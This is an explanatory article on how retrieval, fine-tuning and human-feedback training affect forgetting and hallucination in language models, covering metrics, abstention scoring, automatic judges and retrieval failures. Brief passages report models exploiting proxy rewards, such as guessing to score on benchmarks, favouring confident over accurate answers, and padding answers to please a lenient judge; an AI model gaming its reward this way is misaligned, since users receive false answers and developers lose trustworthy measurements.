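# Forgetting and hallucination when language models are adapted by retrieval, fine-tuning and human feedback

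## What forgetting and hallucination are, and how the three methods change a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. They run the program over an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text closely. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but a hospital or a software company wants answers in a certain form, often about its own material, with few false statements. Adaptation is any later change to the model or its inputs meant to make it better at a particular job.

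Developers usually adapt a language model by giving it documents to read (retrieval), training it further on example answers (fine-tuning), or training it on people's judgements of its answers (human feedback). All three methods can reduce false statements, or hallucinations. However, further training can also make the model lose abilities and facts it already had, which is called forgetting, and some training makes hallucinations more common.

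### What sits in the weights and what sits in the input

A model has two places to draw information from when it answers. One is its weights, billions of numbers that stay the same from one question to the next. Pretraining leaves facts in the weights as a by-product of prediction, because a model continues "The capital of France is" more accurately if its weights favour "Paris". No fact has its own location in the weights, so nobody can correct one by editing a single entry. The stored information also ends at a date, the knowledge cutoff, and includes any errors and outdated information from the training text, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* points out.

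The input is the text the model is given for a single request, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any added documents. "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" is a closed-book question if the model must answer from its weights alone, but it becomes a reading task if the input includes the prize announcement.

Forgetting is a loss caused by training, which changes the weights, so only methods that train the model can cause it. A bad document in the input can make an answer worse, but it doesn't change the model. A change to the weights persists, and because the model uses the same weights for every question, it can alter answers on subjects that nobody considered during training.

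### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of a model's existing knowledge or abilities through later training. The name goes back to McCloskey and Cohen, who in 1989 taught a small neural network the sums that involve a one, then the sums that involve a two, and found that it lost the earlier sums within a few rounds of practice. According to French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), they blamed the network's design, because it stored everything in a single set of shared weights, which also allowed it to generalise.

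French describes the mechanism as movement through a space with one dimension for each weight. Learning the old material moves the network to a point where it answers that material correctly. Learning new material then moves it to a point where the new answers are correct, but ordinary training includes no check that the old ones still are.

The loss need not be total for the name to apply. Work on language models usually treats forgetting as a drop in test scores. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for it. Take a set of benchmarks (standard tests) that have nothing to do with the new training, average the model's scores on them, and call the average C. Then

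forgetting = C(model before training) − C(model after training).

If a model's average score falls from 0.70 to 0.66, its forgetting is 0.04. The average can hide losses on individual subjects, so a model that loses ten points in arithmetic and gains ten in programming has zero forgetting on this measure. When training a model to follow human preferences lowers its benchmark performance, the loss is called the alignment tax.

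Factual forgetting occurs when a model answers a factual question correctly before training and wrongly after it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) attribute this to weight updates that distort knowledge stored during pretraining. They describe a tension between plasticity, the capacity to learn new facts, and stability, the capacity to keep old ones.

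### Hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false, or that the documents it was given do not support. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination. A model that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone has made a factuality error. If a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, and a model's summary says the river rises in the mountains of central Africa, the summary contains a faithfulness error.

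The faithfulness sense is the older one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. The word came to mean a false statement about the world only when people began asking general-purpose models open questions without supplying a source.

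An answer can be a hallucination in one of the two senses but not the other. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a user who asks who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage would be faithful to the passage but false, while giving the current holder's name would be true but unsupported by the passage. If the user had asked who held the office according to the document, copying the name would be both faithful and correct.

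Liu and colleagues deal with such cases by requiring anyone who measures hallucination to state in advance which reference settles what is true and which rule resolves conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that reference and rule. This requirement is sensible when adapting a model, because a change that makes the model stick to its documents will look like an improvement or a setback depending on the reference.

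*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats truth about the world separately, as factuality. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The model answers Tokyo. Under this definition, the answer is a factual error but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. This model needs newer information, and training it to be more careful with what it has would not supply any. But the distinction is hard to apply when the training data can't be inspected, and the user has received a false answer either way. The broader definition, which counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, suits the question of whether adaptation makes a model's answers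 more reliable.

The hallucination rate is the share of answers, or of single claims within answers, that are wrong. A model can lower it without learning anything by abstaining, which means answering "I don't know". Bang and colleagues likewise note that refusals prevent invented content without changing the model's factual knowledge.

### What each method changes

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes only the model's input, not its weights. A search component compares the user's question with a collection of documents, typically by converting each into a list of numbers and looking for the nearest matches, and adds the best passages to the prompt. The system has to look for the right evidence and rely on the right source, and the model then has to use the passage it was given. Huang observes that a failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer.

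Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. The developer collects requests, each with a fixed example answer, and training adjusts the weights to make each successive token of that answer more probable. In symbols, it minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the request, y is the example answer and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Much of what SFT teaches is the form of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with two models that both name George W. Bush when given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, then continues into fragments of loosely related web text, while Tülu 3 405B, which has been through SFT and further training, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

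LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, carries out such training with far fewer trainable numbers. It freezes the original weights and, for a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing B and A restores the original model exactly. While they are in place, the model uses W + BA to produce its answers, so it can still forget even though W is frozen.

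Preference training changes a model's weights to favour the answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request, and developers use those comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores answers. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model. It trains directly on the pairs of answers, widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the starting model. Both methods optimize a proxy for human approval, and approval only partly overlaps with truth. Lambert notes that preference data can favour a confident, supportive answer over an accurate one.

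RL with an automatic reward replaces human judgement with a program that compares the final number with the known solution, or runs the code against tests. The result is the reward. As in RLHF, the training text is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained produced it. In SFT, the text usually comes from other writers or other models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares RL with SFT. RL minimises the average of −A(x, y) log π(y | x), with the answer y now sampled from the model itself. The factor A, the advantage, is the answer's reward relative to the rewards of the model's other answers to the same request. Poor answers usually get a negative A, so RL makes them less probable, whereas SFT only gives the model examples to copy.

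### KL divergence and the penalty on drift

All training moves a model's output probabilities, and the usual gauge of how far they have moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new model P and an old model Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" with probability 0.8 and "Canberra" with probability 0.2, and that training brings both to 0.5. The divergence of the new model from the old is

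0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223.

If training had changed nothing, the result would be 0. If it had raised the probability of "Canberra" to 0.99, the result would be 1.54. The order of the two models also affects the result. Putting the old model first gives 0.193 for the change to equal probabilities. Longer answers have too many possible texts to list, so developers sample answers from the new model and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

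RLHF normally includes this quantity as a penalty. Its objective, in Lambert's account, is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ starting model).

The developer chooses the number β, which sets how heavily the objective penalises drift from the starting model. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to gain reward. The model that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the Australian question, suppose the reward is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". At β = 5, the maximising model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.23, hardly more than at the start. The probability rises to 0.40 at β = 1 and to above 0.999 at β = 0.1. An answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

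The penalty is needed because the reward only approximates what the developer wants, and a model optimized too far for it can produce repetitive or nonsensical text. The penalty protects less directly against forgetting, for two reasons. The starting model in the formula has usually already been through SFT, so the penalty does not restore abilities lost during SFT. Developers also compute the divergence on the training requests, whereas forgetting concerns everything else. Even so, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task, with the starting model as the first argument, was a good predictor of forgetting.

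Self-distillation applies the same idea to SFT by keeping the model's outputs close to those of an earlier or better-informed copy of itself during training. In the version Kaplan and colleagues use, the training loss is the ordinary SFT loss plus λ times the KL divergence between a frozen earlier copy and the model in training. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty, as β does in RLHF.

### The trade-off claim

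The literature tends to discuss reduced hallucination and increased forgetting separately, although a common view links them: the more a developer adapts a model, the less it hallucinates and the more it forgets. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* lists instruction fine-tuning (a form of SFT), RLHF and RAG as ways to reduce hallucination. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the risk that training a model for new tasks will degrade its existing abilities. *SelfAug* (2025) covers both effects, but this does not amount to a trade-off because it attributes the reduction in hallucination to retrieval and the forgetting to fine-tuning.

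Testing the bargain means separating it into two claims:

- **The hallucination claim:** as adaptation increases, the hallucination rate falls.
- **The forgetting claim:** as adaptation increases, the model gets worse at things it could do before.

Either claim could be true without the other. A training run that raises the hallucination rate is evidence against the hallucination claim, and a run that teaches a new skill while the old scores hold steady is evidence against the forgetting claim. There is a trade-off only where both claims hold for the same method over the same range. "More adaptation" also needs a unit, and the natural unit differs by method. For RAG it is the number of retrieved passages, for SFT the number of examples or of passes over them, and for RL the distance in KL divergence. A result in one unit may not carry over to another.

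Forgetting and hallucination can also overlap. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital but, after training on another subject, answers "Sydney". It has lost a fact and now gives a false answer, which would count as both forgetting and hallucination. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" in their paper only for this event. If the model had said that it did not know, the fact would still be inaccessible, but the model would not have made a false statement. When the model keeps answering, each forgotten fact adds to the hallucination rate, which undermines the supposed trade-off of accepting more forgetting to reduce hallucination.

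## Measuring hallucination and lost abilities together

To find out what an adaptation did, a developer has to run the same tests on the model before and after it. One test is not enough. A model that has grown more cautious and a model that has lost facts both give fewer right answers, and a model that writes less makes fewer mistakes whether or not it knows more. Five measurements, taken in this order, separate these cases:

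1. Ask closed-book questions, allow "I don't know", and count right, wrong and abstaining answers.
2. Ask the same questions again with abstention forbidden.
3. Request long answers and check them claim by claim.
4. Ask about facts that the model knew before training and that the training data leaves out.
5. Run general benchmarks for instruction following, reasoning and code.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) made all of these measurements except the one on known facts, for which Kaplan and colleagues provide a method. Chen and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, before and after training them to make fewer false statements.

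### Right, wrong and abstaining answers

An adaptation that lowers a model's accuracy can still raise its score on a measure that penalises errors more than abstentions. Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 closed-book questions. Before adaptation, it gets 500 right and 450 wrong, and abstains on 50. Afterwards, it gets 450 right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 350. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, falls from 50% to 45%, so by that measure the adaptation did harm. If each right answer instead earns one point, each error loses three, and each abstention earns nothing, the score rises from 500 − 3 × 450 = −850 to 450 − 3 × 200 = −150.

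The adaptation removed 250 errors but also lost 50 right answers. If a right answer earns one point, the adapted model scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is more than 50/250, or 0.2 points. Accuracy has no penalty for errors, so the adapted model scores lower on it.

The size of the improvement also depends on what the developer divides the errors by.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
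| Right answers, share of all questions | 50% | 45% |
| Errors, share of all questions | 45% | 20% |
| Errors, share of questions attempted | 47% | 31% |
| Errors, share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 36% |
| Score per 100 questions, 1 point off per error | 5 | 25 |
| Score per 100 questions, 3 points off per error | −85 | −15 |

People call all three error shares the "hallucination rate", so a published rate means little without its definition and test conditions. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the rate for its Astra model from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes meant to give its best estimate of performance. The changes also lowered Astra's rate from about a third of its predecessor's to about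 a fifth. Someone adapting a model should settle the questions, instructions and grading before the first test and keep them the same through the last.

It is useful to keep the result for every question, because totals don't show how many answers moved between categories. In the example, the net loss of 50 right answers might consist of 70 questions that the model no longer answers correctly and 20 that it has started to answer correctly. Of those 70, the model might now answer 30 falsely and say "I don't know" to 40. The 30 false answers are both forgetting and hallucination. For the other 40, the counts don't show whether the model has lost the facts or is withholding them.

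### The same questions with abstention forbidden

Requiring the model to give its best guess on every question distinguishes caution from lost access to facts. If the model then gets 36 of those 40 questions right, training made it more cautious, and it lost very little knowledge. If it gets only 3 right, the facts have become inaccessible.

Chen and colleagues' results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much forbidding abstention in a second round can change the conclusion. After training, their 8-billion-parameter model answered 26.8% of the questions wrongly, down from 71.2%, and abstained on 55.2%. It answered the other 18.0% correctly, slightly less than the 20% or so it got right before training. When it had to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. The model had kept its knowledge but was abstaining on a few questions it would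 have answered correctly, along with many it would have answered wrongly.

Questions with free-form answers suit this test better than multiple choice. On a four-option test, guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, which raises the score of a model that has lost the facts. Some models keep abstaining despite the instruction, and the developer should count those cases separately, not as lost knowledge.

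### What an error should cost

The three-point penalty in the example was not arbitrary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a rule that connects the penalty to how sure a model should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and let an error cost k points. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k,

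while abstaining earns 0. Answering pays when the first quantity is above zero, which rearranges to p > k/(1 + k). To make the threshold equal some chosen confidence t, set k = t/(1 − t), because k/(1 + k) then works out to exactly t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper's text lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering under the three-point penalty.

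When k = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better than "I don't know". Ordinary right-or-wrong grading works this way. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit at all for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. They argue that hallucination persists partly because developers tune models to do well on such tests. These benchmarks can also make it look as though a model has forgotten something, because a model that has learned to abstain will lose points even if its abilities are intact. Abstention therefore needs to be forbidden on the general tests too, or at least counted separately.

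Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the threshold, for instance by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and stating the penalty for an error. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one may each be best under some unstated penalty. Stating the threshold also lets evaluators check whether the model follows it. If a model attempts a question only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, at least about 75% of its attempts should succeed. In the example, 450 of the adapted model's 650 attempts (69%) succeeded, so under a 75% threshold it would still be guessing too often. Its score is therefore negative, below the 0 that a model would get by never answering.

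Choosing t is hard for a general benchmark. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, because the harm varies with the application and its users. A developer adapting a model for one job can choose t more easily, because they know whether an error would mean a wrong opening time or a wrong drug dose, which call for different thresholds. But the paper acknowledges that the rule still treats all errors as equally bad and makes no allowance for hedged or partly right answers.

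### How current models score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs a closed-book benchmark that penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

which is the rule above with a penalty of 1. The questions demand short, exact answers in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model got wrong instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer.

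The current version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. As of early December 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The gap implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. A year earlier, on the original questions, Jackson and colleagues found that only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8.

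Those 12% are still more than half of the questions that Fable 5.2 failed to get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion weights, is third at 8%. A model that small is unlikely to store much specialist knowledge. Its low rate probably reflects frequent abstention, so hallucination rates are useful only alongside accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked a model with about a billion weights first on the older version, at 1%.

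A model's score can also improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain. A developer choosing a model to adapt would want to know both. If the system will look up documents, a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge may be more useful than one that has memorised more facts. Jackson and colleagues make a similar suggestion about models that use tools.

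The Fable 5.2 entry in these rankings is labelled "default fallback", which means that another model can take over some requests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions for the earlier Fable 5. Such a score describes the service a customer uses, which is not quite the same as what one set of weights contains.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or a report can contain thirty statements, some true and some false, so a single right-or-wrong mark is a poor measure of its accuracy. Chen and colleagues instead assess each claim in a long answer separately. One language model extracts the claims, a search finds ten 100-word passages about the subject, and a second language model checks whether the passages support each claim.

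A model can easily lower its hallucination rate, here the share of claims that are false or unsupported, by writing less, so the developer should also record how many correct claims each answer contains. When Chen and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3 model with a reward for answers free of factual errors, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims the model dropped were therefore false or unsupported. If the number of correct claims had fallen to 4, the hallucination rate might have been just as low, but readers would have lost about half of the useful content.

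The method counts a true claim as an error if none of the ten passages mentions it, which is more likely for obscure subjects. The absolute error rate may therefore be too high, but the before-and-after comparison is still valid as long as the passages stay the same.

### Known facts kept out of training

General question sets mix questions the model could answer before it was adapted with questions it could not. To measure factual forgetting, the developer needs a set containing only questions the model could answer, about facts that do not appear in the data used to adapt it.

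If a developer picks the facts to track by asking each question once and keeping the ones the model gets right, the test will overstate how much the model forgets. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right. It will get about 600 right in the first round. If the developer asks those 600 again without any training in between, the model will get only about 360 right and will seem to have forgotten 240 facts. Kaplan and colleagues avoid most of this error by asking each question under several different prompts and keeping only the facts that the model gets right every time. They then set aside some of these known facts and train on others.

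A control run helps identify the cause of a loss. Kaplan and colleagues train one copy of the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts and another on known facts only. If accuracy on the facts they set aside falls only in the first copy, the unknown facts caused the loss, not training itself.

The measured loss can differ almost threefold depending on the baseline. In a test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers, Kaplan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on the held-out facts 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below the highest accuracy that any of their runs reached. Early training can raise accuracy by teaching a model how to answer this kind of question, without adding facts, and this gain hides part of the later loss. Both comparisons belong in the results, because the first shows the change users would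 see and the second better indicates how much knowledge the training made inaccessible.

### General benchmarks

Chen and colleagues use ten benchmarks to check whether the model can still do other tasks. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a language model compares open-ended answers, and in IFEval, a program checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. BBH, GSM8K and Minerva test reasoning and mathematics, while HumanEval and MBPP test writing short programs. They also reuse PopQA and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, this time forbidding the model to abstain.

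One of Chen and colleagues' comparison models learned from a reward called VeriScore, based on the share of its claims that documents supported.

| Benchmark | Before | After VeriScore training |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 |
| ArenaHard | 18.7 | 14.9 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| GPQA | 48.2 | 47.7 |
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| Average of all ten | 61.6 | 59.6 |

The AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points, more than a fifth of its value, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the two-point fall in the average. The average alone might be mistaken for noise, and someone who had run only GPQA and HumanEval would have concluded that the training was harmless.

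Multiple-choice tests miss this kind of damage because a model can still recognise the right option after its own writing has become vague. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore model tended towards high-level, trivially true statements, and that the two open-ended benchmarks were the most sensitive to training against hallucination. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, WinoGrande and HumanEval. None of these six benchmarks rates the overall quality of open-ended writing, so good results on them do not show whether a model has kept that ability.

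Limiting the loss on each benchmark protects a model's abilities better than limiting the average loss. Chen and colleagues' stated rule was to stop training once a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) had lost more than 10% on any one benchmark, but their VeriScore model lost well over 10% on AlpacaEval.

### Automatic judges

Grading free-form answers, checking claims and comparing essays by hand takes too long at this scale, so a language model usually judges all three. If the judge is lenient, it favours the model that guesses more. In the 1,000-question example, a judge that marks 5% of wrong answers as right would add about 22 right answers to the original model's score and 10 to the adapted model's.

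Judges can also reward detail more than accuracy. In one example from Chen and colleagues, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. When they trained the larger model to get higher scores from this judge, its hallucination rate on long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

That raises a doubt about the AlpacaEval result, since AlpacaEval also uses a judge. The VeriScore model's 12.5-point fall more likely reflects worse answers than just the omission of false detail. The model that Chen and colleagues trained with a stricter, all-or-nothing reward also wrote shorter answers with fewer false claims, and its AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9, close to the original 54.7. Having human readers rate the answers would be a better test.

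Changing the judge can shift scores by as much as mild forgetting does. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched several checks to a newer judge in August, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. The same judge should therefore grade the model before and after adaptation, without being told which version it is reading, and a person should grade a sample of the same answers to measure how often the judge is wrong. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges from different companies for some of its other benchmarks, to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family.

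### Comparing methods over many runs

These measurements describe one trained model. They are not enough to compare two training methods, because every method has settings that determine how much the model changes, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the number of passes over the data. Suppose a checkpoint from method A makes errors on 25% of questions and keeps an average benchmark score of 58, while one from method B makes errors on 30% and keeps 60. Method B may have kept the higher score only because its training stopped sooner. If it were trained further, until its error rate fell to 25%, it might keep 59 or it might keep 55, and we can't tell which from these two checkpoints.

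Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with this by training dozens of models with each method under different settings. They plotted each model's performance on the new task against its performance on earlier tasks. A method's Pareto frontier is the set of its models that no other model from that method beats on one axis without losing on the other. If one method's frontier lies above the other's throughout, that method is the better choice whatever the developer's priorities. If the frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much improvement the developer needs on the new task. Chen and colleagues' main tables give one checkpoint per method for each model size, so they are stronger evidence of what those particular models gained and lost than of how the methods rank.

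The first axis should show a hallucination score that penalises errors and rewards correct answers, because a model that never answers would have a perfect error rate. The second axis can show the average score on general benchmarks, with open-ended writing plotted separately so that the average doesn't hide it.

The best of forty runs will look better than it is, because it was selected partly by luck. Testing the final candidates on new questions corrects for this. Forty runs are feasible for models with 3 billion weights, the size Shenfeld and colleagues used, but often not for larger ones. Varying only the learning rate and testing several checkpoints from each run takes less compute. Even a rough frontier provides evidence about the supposed trade-off between hallucination and forgetting. If the frontier slopes downwards, the model loses some of its earlier abilities as it becomes more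 truthful, but where it is flat, the benchmarks detect no such loss.

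## Supplying documents while leaving the weights alone

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting. It can greatly reduce hallucination, but only if the software finds the right text and the model uses it properly. A bad passage can also lead the model to give a wrong answer to a question it would have got right on its own.

### From a document collection to a cited answer

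Suppose a company wants a model to answer staff questions from its handbook. An employee who has been ill for months asks how much unused holiday carries over to next year. The handbook generally allows five days, but the next paragraph allows twenty for people on long-term sick leave.

The software first splits the handbook into passages, typically a few hundred words long. If it cuts between the two paragraphs, one passage will contain the five-day rule without mentioning an exception. Cutting at section boundaries, letting passages overlap and copying the section heading into each passage all make this less likely.

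The software then indexes the passages for searching. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of search. Sparse search, such as the BM25 formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It finds form numbers well, but it may miss "sickness absence" if the employee wrote "ill". Dense search, which compares lists of numbers instead of words, handles paraphrase better but can confuse two forms with similar descriptions. Hybrid search combines the two. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), for example, Setiawan gives the two scores equal weight and keeps the top five passages.

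Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the best few dozen passages and reorders them. It might move the sick-leave rule above the general one, but it can't recover a passage the search missed.

Finally, the software builds a prompt from the question, the top passages and instructions, such as to answer only from the passages. The model writes its answer and can put a passage's label next to each claim, and the software turns these labels into links. A person or a second model still has to check whether the cited passage supports the claim.

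### Why the model forgets nothing but can still answer worse

Removing the passages and the instructions restores the model's earlier behaviour. Until then, the model may fail on questions it could answer before. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment with questions about well-known people and things. The model answered 83.7% correctly with no documents, and about six percentage points fewer with ordinary retrieved passages. It failed on eight questions that it had answered correctly without passages and for which the search had missed the answer. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without passages, but with them it replied that it didn't have enough information.

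When the experimenters supplied three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, probably because they had instructed it to answer only from the context. It followed that instruction even on questions it could otherwise answer. The test without documents had to use a different instruction, so the six-point gap isn't due only to the passages.

A developer who tested known facts only through the finished RAG system would record these eight losses as factual forgetting. Asking the same questions with retrieval switched off would show that the facts are still in the model's weights.

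Models can make unsupported claims when they aren't told to stay within the supplied material. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. These figures fell to 0% and 6% when one added sentence told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something. This was a pilot with 30 cases, but the effect is very large.

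Whether to include such an instruction depends on what counts as a hallucination in the application. For a benefits adviser, abstaining is better because a plausible rule from the model's weights may be out of date. A general assistant is less useful if a bad search stops it from naming Kaepernick's team. It could instead answer from its weights and say that the answer didn't come from the documents.

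Adding more passages doesn't fix poor retrieval. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that increasing the supplied text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly raised the share of questions that the text could answer across three question sets, but increasing it from 6,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. Longer inputs also contain more irrelevant text, and models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long input that they would use at the beginning or end. More retrieval therefore reduces hallucinations only up to a point, and it doesn't increase forgetting because the weights stay the same.

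### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

When a model that answers employees' questions from a handbook gives a wrong answer about holiday, the search may have failed or the model may have misread the handbook. The employee can't tell which happened, and the two faults need different repairs. To identify the fault, the developer has to log the retrieved passages and the full prompt along with each answer.

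| Cause | What the log shows | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant found | Passages on other subjects | Adding missing documents, hybrid search, rewording the query |
| Relevant but insufficient | The right subject without the needed fact | Better splitting, a further search, a partial answer |
| Sufficient but ignored or misread | The needed fact in the prompt, but a different answer or an abstention | Fewer passages, a stronger model, training the model to use documents |
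| Sufficient but false | An answer that matches a wrong or outdated passage | Removing old versions, comparing independent sources |

Two quick checks can find the cause of many wrong answers. The first is to search the collection for the correct answer, which shows whether any document contains it. The second is to paste the right passage into the prompt by hand and ask again, which shows whether the model can use it. If the model then answers correctly, the fault lies in how the documents were split, searched or ranked, or in other passages that distracted the model.

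*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) describes software that saves whatever retrieved text a product reveals and, after each failure, automatically checks that text for the answer. In a third of one product's failures during pilot runs, the product declined to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer, so better search would not have fixed them.

Looking for the answer's exact words is a rough test, because a passage can contain the word "twenty" without being about sick leave. Joren and colleagues use a stricter test, calling the context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text also includes that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

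Applying this definition of sufficient context doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a model can do it while the system is running. On 115 examples labelled by people, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly 93% of the time after seeing one worked example. Searching for the known answer's words was correct 81% of the time. Sufficient context can still be false. For example, a handbook from 2019 may give a definite answer that no longer applies.

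### When the documents are incomplete

Joren and colleagues used this test to separate retrieval errors from model errors. With sufficient context, the models they tested still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, so perfect retrieval would not have eliminated hallucination. With insufficient context, the models were wrong more often and tended to give a false answer instead of abstaining, especially on questions that required combining several facts.

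Adding documents also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is intended, since a model should answer when the documents contain the answer. The drop is harmful when the model answers from passages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer.

Blocking every answer for which the context is insufficient would discard many correct ones, since the models in the study answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes their weights already contained the answer, and sometimes they combined a fact from the passage with one from their weights. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right.

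Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict hallucinations from whether the context was sufficient and how confident the language model said it was. The system abstains when the predicted risk is above a threshold, which the developer can set according to how serious an error would be. Among the questions that the system still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, but for Gemma 27B on the hardest question set, the sufficiency signal gave no improvement over confidence alone.

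These were 2024 models, but newer ones still have trouble with incomplete evidence. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that many models gave plausible answers with no basis in the documents when the evidence was insufficient. Some also abstained when the documents contained the answer, at rates that varied considerably between models.

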